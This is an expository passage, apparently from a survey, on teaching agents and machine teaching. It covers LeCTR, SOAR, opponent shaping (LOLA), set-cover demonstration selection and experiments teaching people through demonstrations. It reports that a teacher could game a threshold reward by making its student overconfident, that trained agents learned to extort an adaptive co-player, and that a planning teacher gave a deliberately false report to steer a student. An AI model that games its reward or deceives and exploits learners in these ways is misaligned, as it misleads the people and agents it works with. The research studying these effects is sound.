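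Without advice, a student with a crude view of the game averaged 1,485 points over its 1,000 training games. With a teacher trained on the second version of the reward, it averaged 2,048 when the teacher did not know the student's intended moves and 2,103 when it did. Zimmer's method reached 2,145, so the much shorter sessions lowered the average only slightly. A student with a better view of the game gained far less from the teacher, averaging 3,235 points with advice and 3,080 without. A hand-tuned rule that corrected only serious mistakes raised that student's average to 3,430.

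They also found that the best player was not the best teacher when six agents each gave students a suggestion every four steps. Playing alone, the best player scored 3,634 points, while the two most helpful teachers scored 2,608 and 2,493, the second of which was the lowest score of the six. This is probably because an expert's best move is often best only if the expert also makes the moves that follow, whereas a student goes back to playing in its own way. The two most helpful teachers had the steadiest scores relative to their averages, but in a further test with 30 identically trained teachers, steadiness had a correlation of only 0.3 with the student's results, so it is a weak guide to who will teach well.

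This kind of teacher is rewarded when it gives the suggestion, whether or not the student learns anything. In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018) tried to reward the learning itself. In their system, LeCTR, two agents learned a joint task, and each could choose whether to ask the other for advice and whether to give it. Training alternated between two phases. In the first, the agents learned the task from scratch using their current advising policies. In the second, LeCTR updated those policies with a reward meant to reflect how much the advised agent had learned.

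In an initial comparison, teachers received the task reward that followed their advice. They learned to recommend the best action every time. The team's score rose while the advice continued, but the students had not learned the task and performed poorly on their own afterwards. Their teachers had never suggested trying any other action.

They then compared six measures of learning in three small tasks. In the repeated game, two agents had to coordinate, each choosing between two actions. In Hallway, the agents had to reach opposite ends of a corridor of 17 squares, and each saw only its own position. Room was the same task on a 17-by-5 grid. The table gives the area under the learning curve.

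| Teacher's reward for a piece of advice | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 272 | 36 | 22 |
| Rise in the team's actual performance | 405 | 21 | 6 |
| Value of the best action minus the student's intended one | 443 | 12 | 11 |
| Fall in the student's training loss | 375 | 13 | 30 |
| Fall in the student's prediction error | 340 | 15 | 25 |
| Size of the gradient in the student's update | 430 | 27 | 56 |
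| One point if the student's own value estimate passes a threshold | 443 | 71 | 79 |

Every reward beat no teaching in the easy game, but only the threshold reward did so in Hallway. The value gap, the quantity Fachantidis and colleagues used, was joint best in the easy game but worst in Hallway. The rise in actual performance is the most direct measure of learning, yet rewarding it worked worst in Room. Omidshafiei and colleagues found this measure very noisy, and it required extra test games after every exchange of advice. They suspect that the threshold worked because it filtered out noise. Results varied so much between runs that the order of the middle rows means little, but the threshold reward's lead in Hallway and Room is large. However, this reward relies on the student's own estimate, so a teacher could also earn the point by making the student overconfident.

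The successful teachers sometimes recommended exploratory actions instead of their own best ones. When each piece of advice carried a half-point penalty in Hallway, one agent took the lead and the other mostly stopped advising. Three older rules that had expert agents advise very freely scored zero in both Hallway and Room.

### Testing a copy of the student

LeCTR's teachers could see the effect of a single piece of advice because their students were simple. Each student updated immediately after each experience and used nothing from memory. Kim and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, extended the method to neural-network students by testing a copy:

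1. The teacher advises the student for a whole episode.
2. The system copies the student and trains the copy briefly on that episode alone.
3. The copy practises without the teacher, and its results determine the teacher's reward.
4. The real student then updates in its usual way, from its full memory.

Earlier advice can't affect the comparison, because the copy has trained only on the new episode. With this method, teachers improved learning in larger tasks where previous approaches had failed.

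The designer has to be able to copy the student, which is easy with software and impossible with a person. If the student is a language model that learns only from a conversation, as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the designer can reset it just by leaving out the conversation.

Like other measures that reward early gains, a brief trial gives the demonstrator little credit for lessons that help only later. It may also exaggerate a lesson's effect, because the copy trains on that lesson alone while the real student mixes it with older material.

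### SOAR: a language model that writes problems for its copy

The most thorough test of this approach so far is SOAR, in which Sundaram and colleagues rewarded one copy of a language model for writing practice problems that helped another. Reinforcement learning improves a model's mathematics by reinforcing its correct answers, so a model that never answers correctly has nothing to learn from. Sundaram and colleagues wanted to help a model in that position. They took three collections of competition problems and kept the problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, had failed in all 128 attempts. They used half of these for training and half for the final test.

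The teacher's prompt listed broad topics such as algebra and geometry, but the teacher never saw the hard problems. It wrote sets of 64 problems with answers. Four copies of the student trained on each set for ten steps and then attempted a sample of 64 hard problems. The teacher's reward was the copies' average gain in accuracy.

The copies then reverted to the earlier version of the student. Every problem in a set received the same reward, so useless problems in a good set were rewarded as much as useful ones, and only repetition over many sets could distinguish them.

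SOAR promoted a student to be the new baseline when the average reward over three teacher steps was high enough. It chose the median of the four students trained on the best set of problems, which presumably reduced the risk of promoting one that had merely been lucky. The teacher's reward then fell, because problems that had helped the old student helped the new one less. In one run, promotions came at about steps 27 and 86, and no run had more than four promotions.

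The teacher had to learn from very small improvements. The threshold for promotion was a gain of 0.01, which is less than one extra correct answer on 64 problems. *GASP* (2026), which presents a related method for programming problems, describes a practical limitation of SOAR: the reward can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. Training one teacher took about 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors.

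To test the results, the researchers trained new students on the hard training problems, with and without extra material. The table shows the percentage of unseen hard problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts. Where an entry has two numbers, the first is for a teacher trained on the MATH problems and the second is for a teacher trained on the HARP problems.

| Student's training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
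|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| With 128 problems from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| With 128 problems from a finished SOAR teacher | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 / 11.1 |
| With the sets that led to SOAR promotions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6 / 12.0 |
| With 128 real problems from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

(The untrained student's scores are above zero because a problem that defeated the model 128 times can still yield to a new attempt.)

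SOAR's problems roughly doubled the student's score on MATH compared with training on the hard problems alone. Computing power doesn't explain the gain, since making four times as many attempts at each hard problem during training raised the score only to 12.4%. But the students still solved only 1.7% of the hard MATH problems on a single attempt, up from 0.5%.

Training made the model a better teacher, but it was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself. Sundaram and colleagues also found that problems from the untrained teacher sometimes worked just as well as those from the trained one. Rewarding the teacher mainly made it produce good problem sets more reliably.

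The teacher rewarded for difficulty earned nothing for a problem that the student never solved, and otherwise earned the proportion of the student's attempts that failed. This reward doesn't require training students, but the teacher's problems became repetitive. A set of 128 of its problems scored about 11 on a measure of how many distinct ideas the set contains, compared with 32 to 35 for the SOAR teachers and 35 for the untrained teacher. Its students also did worse on average than the SOAR teachers' students on MATH and HARP, though the results varied widely. On MATH, the standard deviation was 7.5 points for its students and 3.7 for the SOAR teachers' students. On OlympiadBench, the SOAR teacher trained on MATH was no better than the one rewarded for difficulty.

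Many of the useful problems had wrong answers. One of the sampled problems asks for the value of x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), which can't be found without knowing f(x), and gives the answer as 2. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the problems:

| Source of problems | Well-posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Teacher rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% |
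| Finished SOAR teachers | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| Sets that led to promotions | 64.6% | 32.8% |

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a well-posed question matters more than a correct answer. Correct answers aren't necessary, since the sets that led to promotions helped students even though two thirds of their answers were wrong. The evidence that the sets helped because their questions were well-posed is weaker. Their questions were only slightly more likely to be well-posed than those from the teacher rewarded for difficulty. They were also more varied, which explains the benefit at least as well. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that varied one and held the other fixed.

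### Calculating the effect of a lesson

A demonstrator that knows the student's learning rule can calculate the effect of a lesson without running a trial. Let θ be the student's current parameters, d the demonstration, and θ′ the student's parameters after one update. The demonstrator's reward R depends on θ′, and θ′ depends on d. The chain rule of calculus then gives

dR/dd = (dθ′/dd) × (dR/dθ′)

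The first factor is how much a small change in the demonstration would change what the student learns. The second is how much that change would affect the demonstrator's reward. The demonstrator should increase d if the product of the two factors is positive and decrease d if it is negative.

Many students learn by reducing an error ℓ(θ, d), with the update θ′ = θ − α ∂ℓ/∂θ, where α is the step size. In that case

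dθ′/dd = −α ∂²ℓ/∂d∂θ

This is the second-order gradient that Dafoe and colleagues mentioned in their research agenda. It is a derivative of a derivative because the demonstrator adjusts something that adjusts the student.

For a simple example, suppose the coffee machine has a strength dial that runs from −10 to 10. The robot sets it to 0, and the right setting is 1. When the robot sees someone use setting d, it moves a quarter of the way from its own setting towards d:

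θ′ = θ + ¼(d − θ)

The demonstrator's reward is R = −(θ′ − 1)², which is highest when the robot ends up at 1. An expert making good coffee would use d = 1, and the robot would move to 0.25. There, the first factor is ¼ and the second is −2 × (0.25 − 1) = 1.5, so the gradient is 0.375 and turning the dial further would increase the reward. The gradient is zero only when θ′ = 1, which requires d = 4.

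The best single demonstration is therefore four times as strong as the coffee should be. A reward for fast learning and a student that adjusts cautiously are enough to produce this exaggeration, without any instruction to exaggerate. The exaggeration shrinks when there is more time. If the demonstrator can repeat the same setting five times before the test, the best setting is about 1.31.

It also shrinks when the demonstrator has to drink the coffee. Suppose its task return is −(d − 1)² and the learning reward has weight w, as in the formula U = G − C + w × L with no other costs. The best single demonstration is then

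d = (16 + 4w)/(16 + w)

This gives 1 when w is 0, about 1.18 when w is 1, and 2.5 when w is 16. It approaches 4 only when the coffee hardly matters.

All of this depends on the learner model being accurate. If the robot actually moves halfway towards what it sees, a demonstration of 4 takes it to 2, and it is as wrong as before in the opposite direction. If the demonstrator doesn't correct its assumption, it calculates that a robot at 2 needs to see −2, which takes the robot back to 0, and the cycle repeats. An expert who simply makes good coffee, demonstrating 1 each time, would take the same robot to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, halving the error with each demonstration.

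A demonstrator can avoid misjudging a student's learning rate by watching how the student responds. A robot that moved two units after seeing 4 must have a rate of one half, and the demonstrator can use that figure in the next lesson. If the demonstrator has only one lesson and thinks that rates of a quarter and a half are equally likely, showing a setting of 2.4 gives the lowest expected squared error. The robot then ends up at 0.6 or 1.2, and in either case it is closer to the target than an ordinary demonstration would bring it.

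Real students have many parameters and take many steps, so carrying the demonstrator's calculation back through every update takes a lot of memory and computation. To avoid this, Sundaram and colleagues treated the student's improvement as an ordinary reward. This also meant they didn't need formulas for how each problem would change the student.

### The same calculation with a selfish aim

The chain rule still applies when the demonstrator doesn't want the student to succeed. If a coffee seller profits when the robot uses setting 2, the same calculation leads the seller to demonstrate setting 8. The student's learning rule hasn't changed, so dθ′/dd is the same. Only dR/dθ′ differs, because it depends on what the demonstrator is rewarded for.

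In fact, researchers developed much of this mathematics for self-interested agents. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA in which each agent takes account of how its behaviour will affect another agent's next update. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected returns, and θ₁ and θ₂ their parameters. An ordinary learner improves V₁ as things stand. A LOLA agent instead improves V₁ as it will be after the other agent's update, which it approximates as

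V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

where ∇₂ means the gradient with respect to θ₂. If the other agent simply climbs its own gradient, then Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where η is its step size. Substituting this and differentiating the influence on Δθ₂ gives the LOLA update, with δ as the first agent's own step size:

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The last factor, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how the first agent's behaviour changes the second agent's learning, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much the first agent gains from that change. Replacing V₁ in the second term with the second agent's test score would make the first agent a teacher, because it would then shape the second agent's learning to raise that score instead of its own return.

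Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary learners ended up defecting. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, and cooperated out of self-interest.

LOLA has the same weakness as the demonstrator with the dial. *COLA* (2022) notes that LOLA assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner with a particular learning rate, which may differ from the real one. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other isn't trying to shape it. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to its assumption that the opponent will respond as predicted.

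Yang and colleagues reduced the guesswork by waiting for the other agent to update. Their agents give each other rewards. After the recipient has learned from a reward, the giver measures its own return in a new episode and uses the chain rule to adjust the rewards it gives. In one test, Escape Room, an agent earns 10 points for leaving by a door that opens only while others hold a lever. Agents lose a point for moving to the lever, and ordinary learners never achieved a positive score. Agents that learned to reward others for helping consistently found the best solution.

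Their agents were as selfish as LOLA's, since each chose its incentives to raise its own return. But the incentives were separate from the agent's actions, so it could influence others without changing how it performed its own task. A demonstrator teaches by performing the task, so it has to perform differently to change what its observers learn.

Later methods require less knowledge of the other agent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one, Advantage Alignment, which replaces the second derivatives with a simple product. An agent becomes more likely to take actions that benefit another agent if its own recent actions turned out better than expected, and less likely if they turned out worse.

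Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, did not use an explicit learner model. They first trained an agent against many fixed strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, until it could identify an opponent and adapt to it within a single game of 100 rounds. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the reward. The first agent was exploitable because it adjusted quickly to what it saw, an ability that would be an advantage in a student.

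When two such extorters trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also ended up cooperating. But when the researchers told the agents at the start of each game who their opponent was, so that they no longer had to learn it from the opponent's behaviour, the agents went back to defecting.

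## Choosing demonstrations for a student whose learning rule is known

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose the best lessons when, as in the example of the strength dial, the demonstrator knows exactly how its student learns. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the inverse of machine learning. Machine learning starts with examples and produces a model, while machine teaching starts with the model the student should end up with and looks for the examples that would produce it. In the usual form of the problem, the teacher chooses a set of lessons D to

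minimise cost(D), subject to risk(θ) ≤ ε

where θ is what the student learns from D, the risk is how far θ falls short of the target, and the cost is usually just the number of lessons. This is the time-to-threshold measure again, for a demonstrator that has no task of its own and so gives up nothing by teaching.

### Two examples instead of two thousand

The teaching dimension of a target is the smallest number of examples needed to teach it to a given student. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) traces the concept to Goldman and Kearns (1995), among others. This number can be small, for example in a one-dimensional problem.

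Suppose a student robot has to learn how long coffee can stand on a hot plate before someone should throw it away, with time scaled from 0 to 1. Each example is a pot's age, labelled "keep" or "discard". The student knows that there is a single cut-off, and it rules out every value that contradicts an example. The true cut-off must then lie in the gap between the oldest pot labelled "keep" and the youngest labelled "discard", and the student has learned enough when that gap is no wider than ε.

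If the pots have random ages, the gap after n examples averages about 2/n. A student that chooses its own questions can do much better by always asking about the middle of the gap, which halves it each time. A teacher that knows the cut-off is 0.3146 can show just two pots, one aged 0.314 that is fine and one aged 0.315 that isn't.

| Who chooses the examples | Examples needed | For ε = 0.001 | For ε = 0.000001 |
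|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 2/ε | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| The student | log₂(1/ε) | 10 | 20 |
| The teacher | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The teacher needs the same number of examples whatever the precision, but that number depends completely on the student's learning rule. A student that just memorised its examples would know what to do with only those two pots. A student that adjusted its estimate slightly after each example would need many more examples, however well the teacher chose them.

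### What a demonstrated choice rules out

In a task with many steps, a student that uses inverse reinforcement learning has to find the reward. Researchers usually assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. The student knows the features but not the weights.

Let μ(s, a) be the total of each feature, discounted over time, that the demonstrator expects if it takes action a in state s and then continues in the best way. If it chooses a when it could have chosen b, the student can conclude that

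w · [μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] ≥ 0

This inequality divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary and rules out everything on one side. The remaining side is called a half-space, and the student's remaining uncertainty is the region where the half-spaces from all such inequalities overlap.

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) uses the example of a delivery robot that is penalised for entering mud. Suppose the penalty for entering a patch equals that for taking three steps. If the robot takes a detour of two extra steps around a patch, the student learns that the penalty is at least two steps. If it drives through another patch because the detour would add four, the student learns that the penalty is at most four. On a square grid, detours always add an even number of steps, so any penalty strictly between two and four predicts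 the same behaviour around a single patch. The two demonstrations therefore teach the student what to do there, although it still doesn't know the exact penalty.

In Brown and Niekum's definition of success, the teacher only has to narrow the region of rewards that fit the demonstrations down to those under which its own policy is optimal. Some of an expert's demonstrations narrow it far more than others. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a six-cell grid in which the expert avoids the one grey cell. The expert's path from one starting cell leaves open the possibility that grey and white cells are equally bad, but a single demonstration from the top right corner gives the student all the information that the complete policy would.

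### Covering every half-space

Cakmak and Lopes proposed a method for choosing such demonstrations in 2012. They measured the student's uncertainty by drawing random weights and counting how many were still consistent with the demonstrations. Their algorithm repeatedly added the demonstration that reduced this count the most, and stopped when the count fell below a chosen level.

Brown and Niekum found several faults with this. A small remaining region doesn't guarantee good behaviour, so the designer has to tune the stopping level for every task. Random sampling also estimates volumes badly when there are many features. The oddest fault occurs when two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both. The student then learns that each is at least as good as the other, so the surviving weights lie on a flat surface, which has no volume. The algorithm calculates that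 no uncertainty remains and stops, even if it has hardly taught anything.

Their own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, doesn't measure volumes:

1. Compute the optimal policy and the feature totals μ for each state and action.
2. List the half-spaces that define the rewards under which this policy is optimal.
3. Remove the redundant ones, which the others already imply. Linear programming does this efficiently.
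4. Generate the expert's demonstration from each possible starting state and note which half-spaces on the list it conveys.
5. Pick the demonstration that covers the most half-spaces still on the list, cross them off, and repeat until none is left.

Finding the smallest collection that covers a whole list is known in computer science as the set cover problem. The greedy choice in step 5 is the standard shortcut, though it won't always find the smallest set. Brown and Niekum give its guarantee as 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which is the usual lower bound on how much a greedy choice covers compared with the best choice of the same size.

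They compared the two methods in 20 random grid worlds with eight features, where each lesson was one action in one state.

| Method | Lessons | Student's wrong actions | Loss in return | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 s |
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 s |

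The newer method, set cover, uses more lessons than the older one, which stopped before it had taught the task. Set cover improved the student's behaviour and reduced the computing time.

Brown and Niekum also used it as a benchmark for students that ask their own questions. A student that always asked about the state where it was least sure what to do learned no faster than one asking at random. A student that asked about the state where its mistakes could plausibly be most serious learned almost as fast as one taught using set cover.

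Every demonstration here is ordinary expert behaviour, and the demonstrator teaches only by choosing where each one begins. In the kitchen, it would invite the robot to watch on the morning when the jar is empty. This is easy when the teacher can arrange the situation. If the jar is full every time the robot is there, the demonstrator's ordinary behaviour won't include anything useful for the robot to see, and it would have to open the cupboard just to teach.

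### Watching the student between lessons

A set-cover teacher plans the whole course in advance, and carries on with it even if the student misunderstands the first lesson. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the teacher look at the student's current policy before choosing each demonstration. Their student doesn't rule rewards out. It adjusts its weights a little after every lesson:

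new w = w + η (features in the demonstration − features the student would have met)

where η is the step size and both totals start from the same state. If the student would have driven over grass twice and the demonstrator avoids it, the weight on grass goes down.

They studied two teachers. The all-knowing one has access to the student's weights, its step size and a set of target weights w*. It chooses the available demonstration that would move the student's weights closest to w*. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable shortfall in return. For example, if each demonstration removes a tenth of the remaining error, cutting the error to a tenth of its initial value takes about 22 demonstrations, and cutting it to a hundredth takes about 44. The proof assumes that the student can represent the task and that the teacher always has a demonstration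 that would move the student in roughly the right direction.

The black-box teacher knows neither the student's learning rule nor its weights. It tests the student every few lessons and then demonstrates in the situation where the student's return differs most from the teacher's, but this method has no guarantee.

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested both teachers on a simulated driver that could already avoid cars and stones but still had to learn to stay off grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of a carpool lane. It learned much faster with either teacher than with one that picked demonstrations at random. On the carpool lane, the black-box teacher did even better than the all-knowing one, because it directly targeted the student's worst mistakes while the other tried to match a set of weights.

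But the same rule failed badly in another test, where the carpool lane was worth using unless police were present. A student with one weight per feature couldn't learn this. The black-box teacher saw a large gap there and demonstrated that lane repeatedly, and the student ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations. The problem went away when the student could also use squared terms. A large gap shows that there is something to learn, but not that the student is learning it. A teacher rewarded for learning progress would have received no reward for those lessons, which would have given it a reason to demonstrate something else.

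Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, found a rule that needs only the two policies. They define the difficulty of a demonstration for an agent as one divided by the probability that the agent would act that way, multiplying the probabilities of all the actions in it. The teacher then shows the demonstration with the highest value of

difficulty for the student / difficulty for the teacher

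Suppose that on an empty-jar morning the coffee demonstrator would fetch supplies from the cupboard with probability 0.9 and the robot would do so with probability 0.05, a ratio of 18. For the everyday routine, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and the ratio is about 1.1. Dividing by the teacher's difficulty keeps the teacher's quirks out of the lesson, because it lowers the ratio for actions that are rare for the teacher too. For example, if the demonstrator wipes the jar with its sleeve with probability 0.02 and the robot does so with probability 0.01, the ratio is only 2, even though this is the hardest of the three behaviors for the student.

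Yengera and colleagues prove that, if the student learns in small enough steps, demonstrations that are harder for the student and easier for the teacher speed up learning on average. This holds for a student that infers rewards and, with an approximation, for one that imitates. They prove the log(1/ε) result only for the student that infers rewards, in deterministic tasks whose reward is a weighted sum.

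In a similar driving simulation, the new teacher outperformed random selection, set cover and teachers that used only one of the two difficulties. It also beat the all-knowing teacher, which did poorly when the reward was no longer a simple weighted sum and steering towards fixed weights no longer worked well. The black-box teacher was about as good, but it needs the true reward. The new teacher also detected when the student was getting worse at something it had mastered, and went back to it. Checking the student only once every 40 lessons hardly worsened the results.

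These teachers all look one lesson ahead. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) instead treats teaching as a planning problem in which the state is everything the student has seen so far. The student tries options with unknown odds of success, and the teacher reports whether each attempt succeeded. In one illustration, the student begins with a poor option. An honest teacher would probably report failure, but the planning teacher reports success because the student will then try similar options, and the best one is nearby. Like the overly strong coffee, this false example leads a particular student to the right answer but could mislead anyone else listening.

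### One demonstration for a mixed class

Students who watch the same demonstration may differ in what they are able to do. Lopes and Melo studied classes of students that use inverse reinforcement learning. They found that one demonstration can teach the whole class only if the target reward makes the same policy optimal for every student. Otherwise, no shared demonstration will work, however long it is. But when students are learning to classify, a teacher can usually make up for their differences with more examples.

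In their example, a student can go straight to a place worth 1 point per step or try for a place worth 2. For student A, the first move towards the better place always succeeds. For student B it succeeds with probability p, and B can try again if it fails. Trying is the best choice for B as well if

p > (1 − γ) / [γ (2γ − 1)]

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the limit is about 0.14, so the same demonstration can teach both A and B even if B fails five times out of six. With γ at 0.8, the limit rises to about 0.42. Below the limit, showing the ambitious route teaches A correctly and misleads B, and showing the safe route does the opposite. A demonstration that leaves out that choice teaches neither of them what to do there.

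This depends on each student assuming that the demonstrated action is also best for itself. A student that knew the demonstrator had different abilities could infer the reward and make its own plan.

Lopes and Melo first show the whole class the demonstrations that suit everyone, then show each student whatever else that student needs. They tested this in four small settings with two students each. In one, people relearned how to brush their teeth, and one of them couldn't hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. In another, pupils learned addition, and one could remember the digit to carry while the other had to write it down. The table gives the teaching effort, which is the number of demonstrated states divided by the number of states in the task.

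| Setting | Separate lessons | Shared lessons first |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Addition | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Random tasks | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| Students with different discount factors | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both approaches taught every student perfectly. Sharing reduced the teaching effort by 30% in the random tasks, by 11% in brushing and not at all in the other two. Giving both students the course designed for one of them took less effort, but in the brushing task it lost 4% of the achievable value when they followed one student's course and 50% when they followed the other's.

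### Testing the theory on people

All these methods need a model of the student. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* explicitly assumes that the teacher knows both the target reward and how the student will interpret a demonstration. When the student is a person, the teacher has to guess how they will interpret it.

In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested that guess on 162 people. Participants watched an agent play three simple grid games, one of them a disguised version of the delivery task, and then had to find the best path in new situations. In the first of two experiments, some participants saw demonstrations selected using set cover, while others saw the same number of less informative ones.

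The set-cover group found the best path in 61% of tests, compared with 65% for the group with moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for the group with the least informative. With 54 participants, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they show no sign of the advantage the theory predicts. Participants also tended to rate the more informative demonstrations as less informative. A perfect student needs only two or three well-chosen examples, but most people probably need some redundant ones too.

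Not all people learn by inferring rewards. The researchers sorted the participants' comments by how they seemed to be learning. A little over half described something like working out what each feature was worth, while others described memorising patterns and copying moves.

The second experiment used five demonstrations and tested scaffolding, the classroom practice of starting with easy material and building up. Scaffolding made no difference overall. On the hardest tests, people who saw the demonstrations in order of increasing difficulty scored 34%, while people who saw only difficult ones scored 46%. Reversing the order gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the measure of difficulty was wrong. Making successive demonstrations look alike, so that the one relevant change stood out, worked better, raising scores on hard tests from 31% to 45%.

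Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the problem was what people compared each demonstration with. The standard method compares the robot's path with paths that differ by one wrong move, but people are more likely to compare it with what they expected the robot to do. Someone who has just watched the robot avoid mud will expect it to avoid mud again, so it would be informative to show it driving through mud next. The new method modeled the person's current beliefs and chose the demonstrations that would contradict them most. The researchers also tried introducing the reward's features gradually, a couple at a time. They recruited 216 people, and the table gives the share of tests answered correctly.

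| Demonstrations chosen by | Features introduced gradually? | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Standard method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| The person's beliefs | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| The person's beliefs | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Taking beliefs into account raised the average on hard tests from 37% to 44% and lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. The gain on hard tests was barely statistically significant, and the overall difference was not significant. The loss on easy tests came entirely from the group that saw all the features at once. Lee and colleagues think the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. The group that got both changes did at least as well as any other on every measure in the table, though it reported the most mental effort.

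Every group in this study saw demonstrations that would have left a perfect student with the same amount of uncertainty. A demonstrator rewarded for reducing the uncertainty in its learner model would therefore have received the same reward for all four courses, including the one after which people got a quarter of the easy questions wrong. A reward based on people's test scores would have differed between the courses, but it would have been much noisier.

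The next step was to use test answers to correct the model. This is awkward with half-spaces, because a wrong answer can contradict something the person was supposed to have learned, and no set of weights satisfies both. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) therefore uses a particle filter, a large collection of guesses about what the person believes. Each demonstration or answer makes some guesses more likely and others less. If the person gets a test wrong, the system gives feedback, demonstrates the missed point again as simply as possible and keeps testing until the person gets it right.

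Lee (2024) reports in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* that a combination of better-chosen demonstrations, corrections and extra practice reduced the reward people lost through wrong answers by 41% compared with a baseline. This is the most encouraging result of the series, but it can't be attributed to the demonstrations alone. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), concludes that the best way to teach probably depends on the task.

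*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same kind of model for groups. It describes a fixed course of demonstrations aimed at misconceptions that learners are likely to share. The same model could also be used to tailor the course to one person.

### Coaching people who teach robots

Machine teaching can also help when a person teaches a robot. If the designer knows the robot's learning rule and picks a practice task with a known solution, a computer can calculate the ideal lesson and show a novice teacher how far their own lesson falls short of it.

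Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tried this with 20 novices and a robot arm. The novices used a slider to score a movement the arm might make in each of eight situations, rather than performing the task themselves. The robot's algorithm needs at least eight scores to make its estimate, so the novices had to score each movement carefully. Half the novices practised with the ideal score displayed beside their own, and the other half without it.

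Some of the ideal scores are hard to guess. In one exercise, the movement that reaches the target gets the lowest score, because the reward penalises large movements that could damage the arm. Sun and colleagues report that guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the practice task of reaching a point, and by 70% on a second task, reaching a line, for which nobody had received guidance. The groups were small and the two tasks were similar, so it's unclear how far the skill would carry over.

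They also cite an earlier experiment in which trainees gave real demonstrations. After similar guidance, the accuracy of the skills the trainees taught the robot improved by 79%.

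## How showing a task differs from doing it

People perform a task differently when somebody is learning from them, even without knowing any machine teaching or seeing an ideal lesson. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner works efficiently and keeps the raw meat away from other food. When teaching a beginner, they make sure the beginner sees them wash their hands thoroughly after handling the chicken, because this shows that raw meat must not touch the other ingredients. Ho and colleagues modelled mathematically how a teacher would choose such a performance, then tested whether people behave like the model.

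### Choosing a performance for what it tells the observer

The model starts with someone who is only doing the task. Let Q(s, a) again be the total future reward this person expects after action a in state s. They choose better actions more often, but they sometimes slip:

P_do(a | s, R) = exp[Q(s, a)/λ] / sum over a′ of exp[Q(s, a′)/λ]

Here R is the reward they pursue, and λ sets how error-prone they are. When λ is close to zero they always take the best action, and when it is very large they act at random. The probability of a whole performance j, written P_do(j | R), is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

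Next comes an observer who does inverse reinforcement learning with Bayes' rule, assuming that the performer is only doing the task:

P_obs(R | j) = P_do(j | R) P(R) / sum over R′ of P_do(j | R′) P(R′)

where P(R) is how likely the observer thought each reward was beforehand. A teacher then picks a performance according to how strongly it would lead this observer to the true reward:

P_show(j | R) = P_obs(R | j)^α / sum over j′ of P_obs(R | j′)^α

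The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher favors convincing performances. When α is zero, the teacher picks a performance at random, and when α is very high, the teacher almost always picks the most convincing one.

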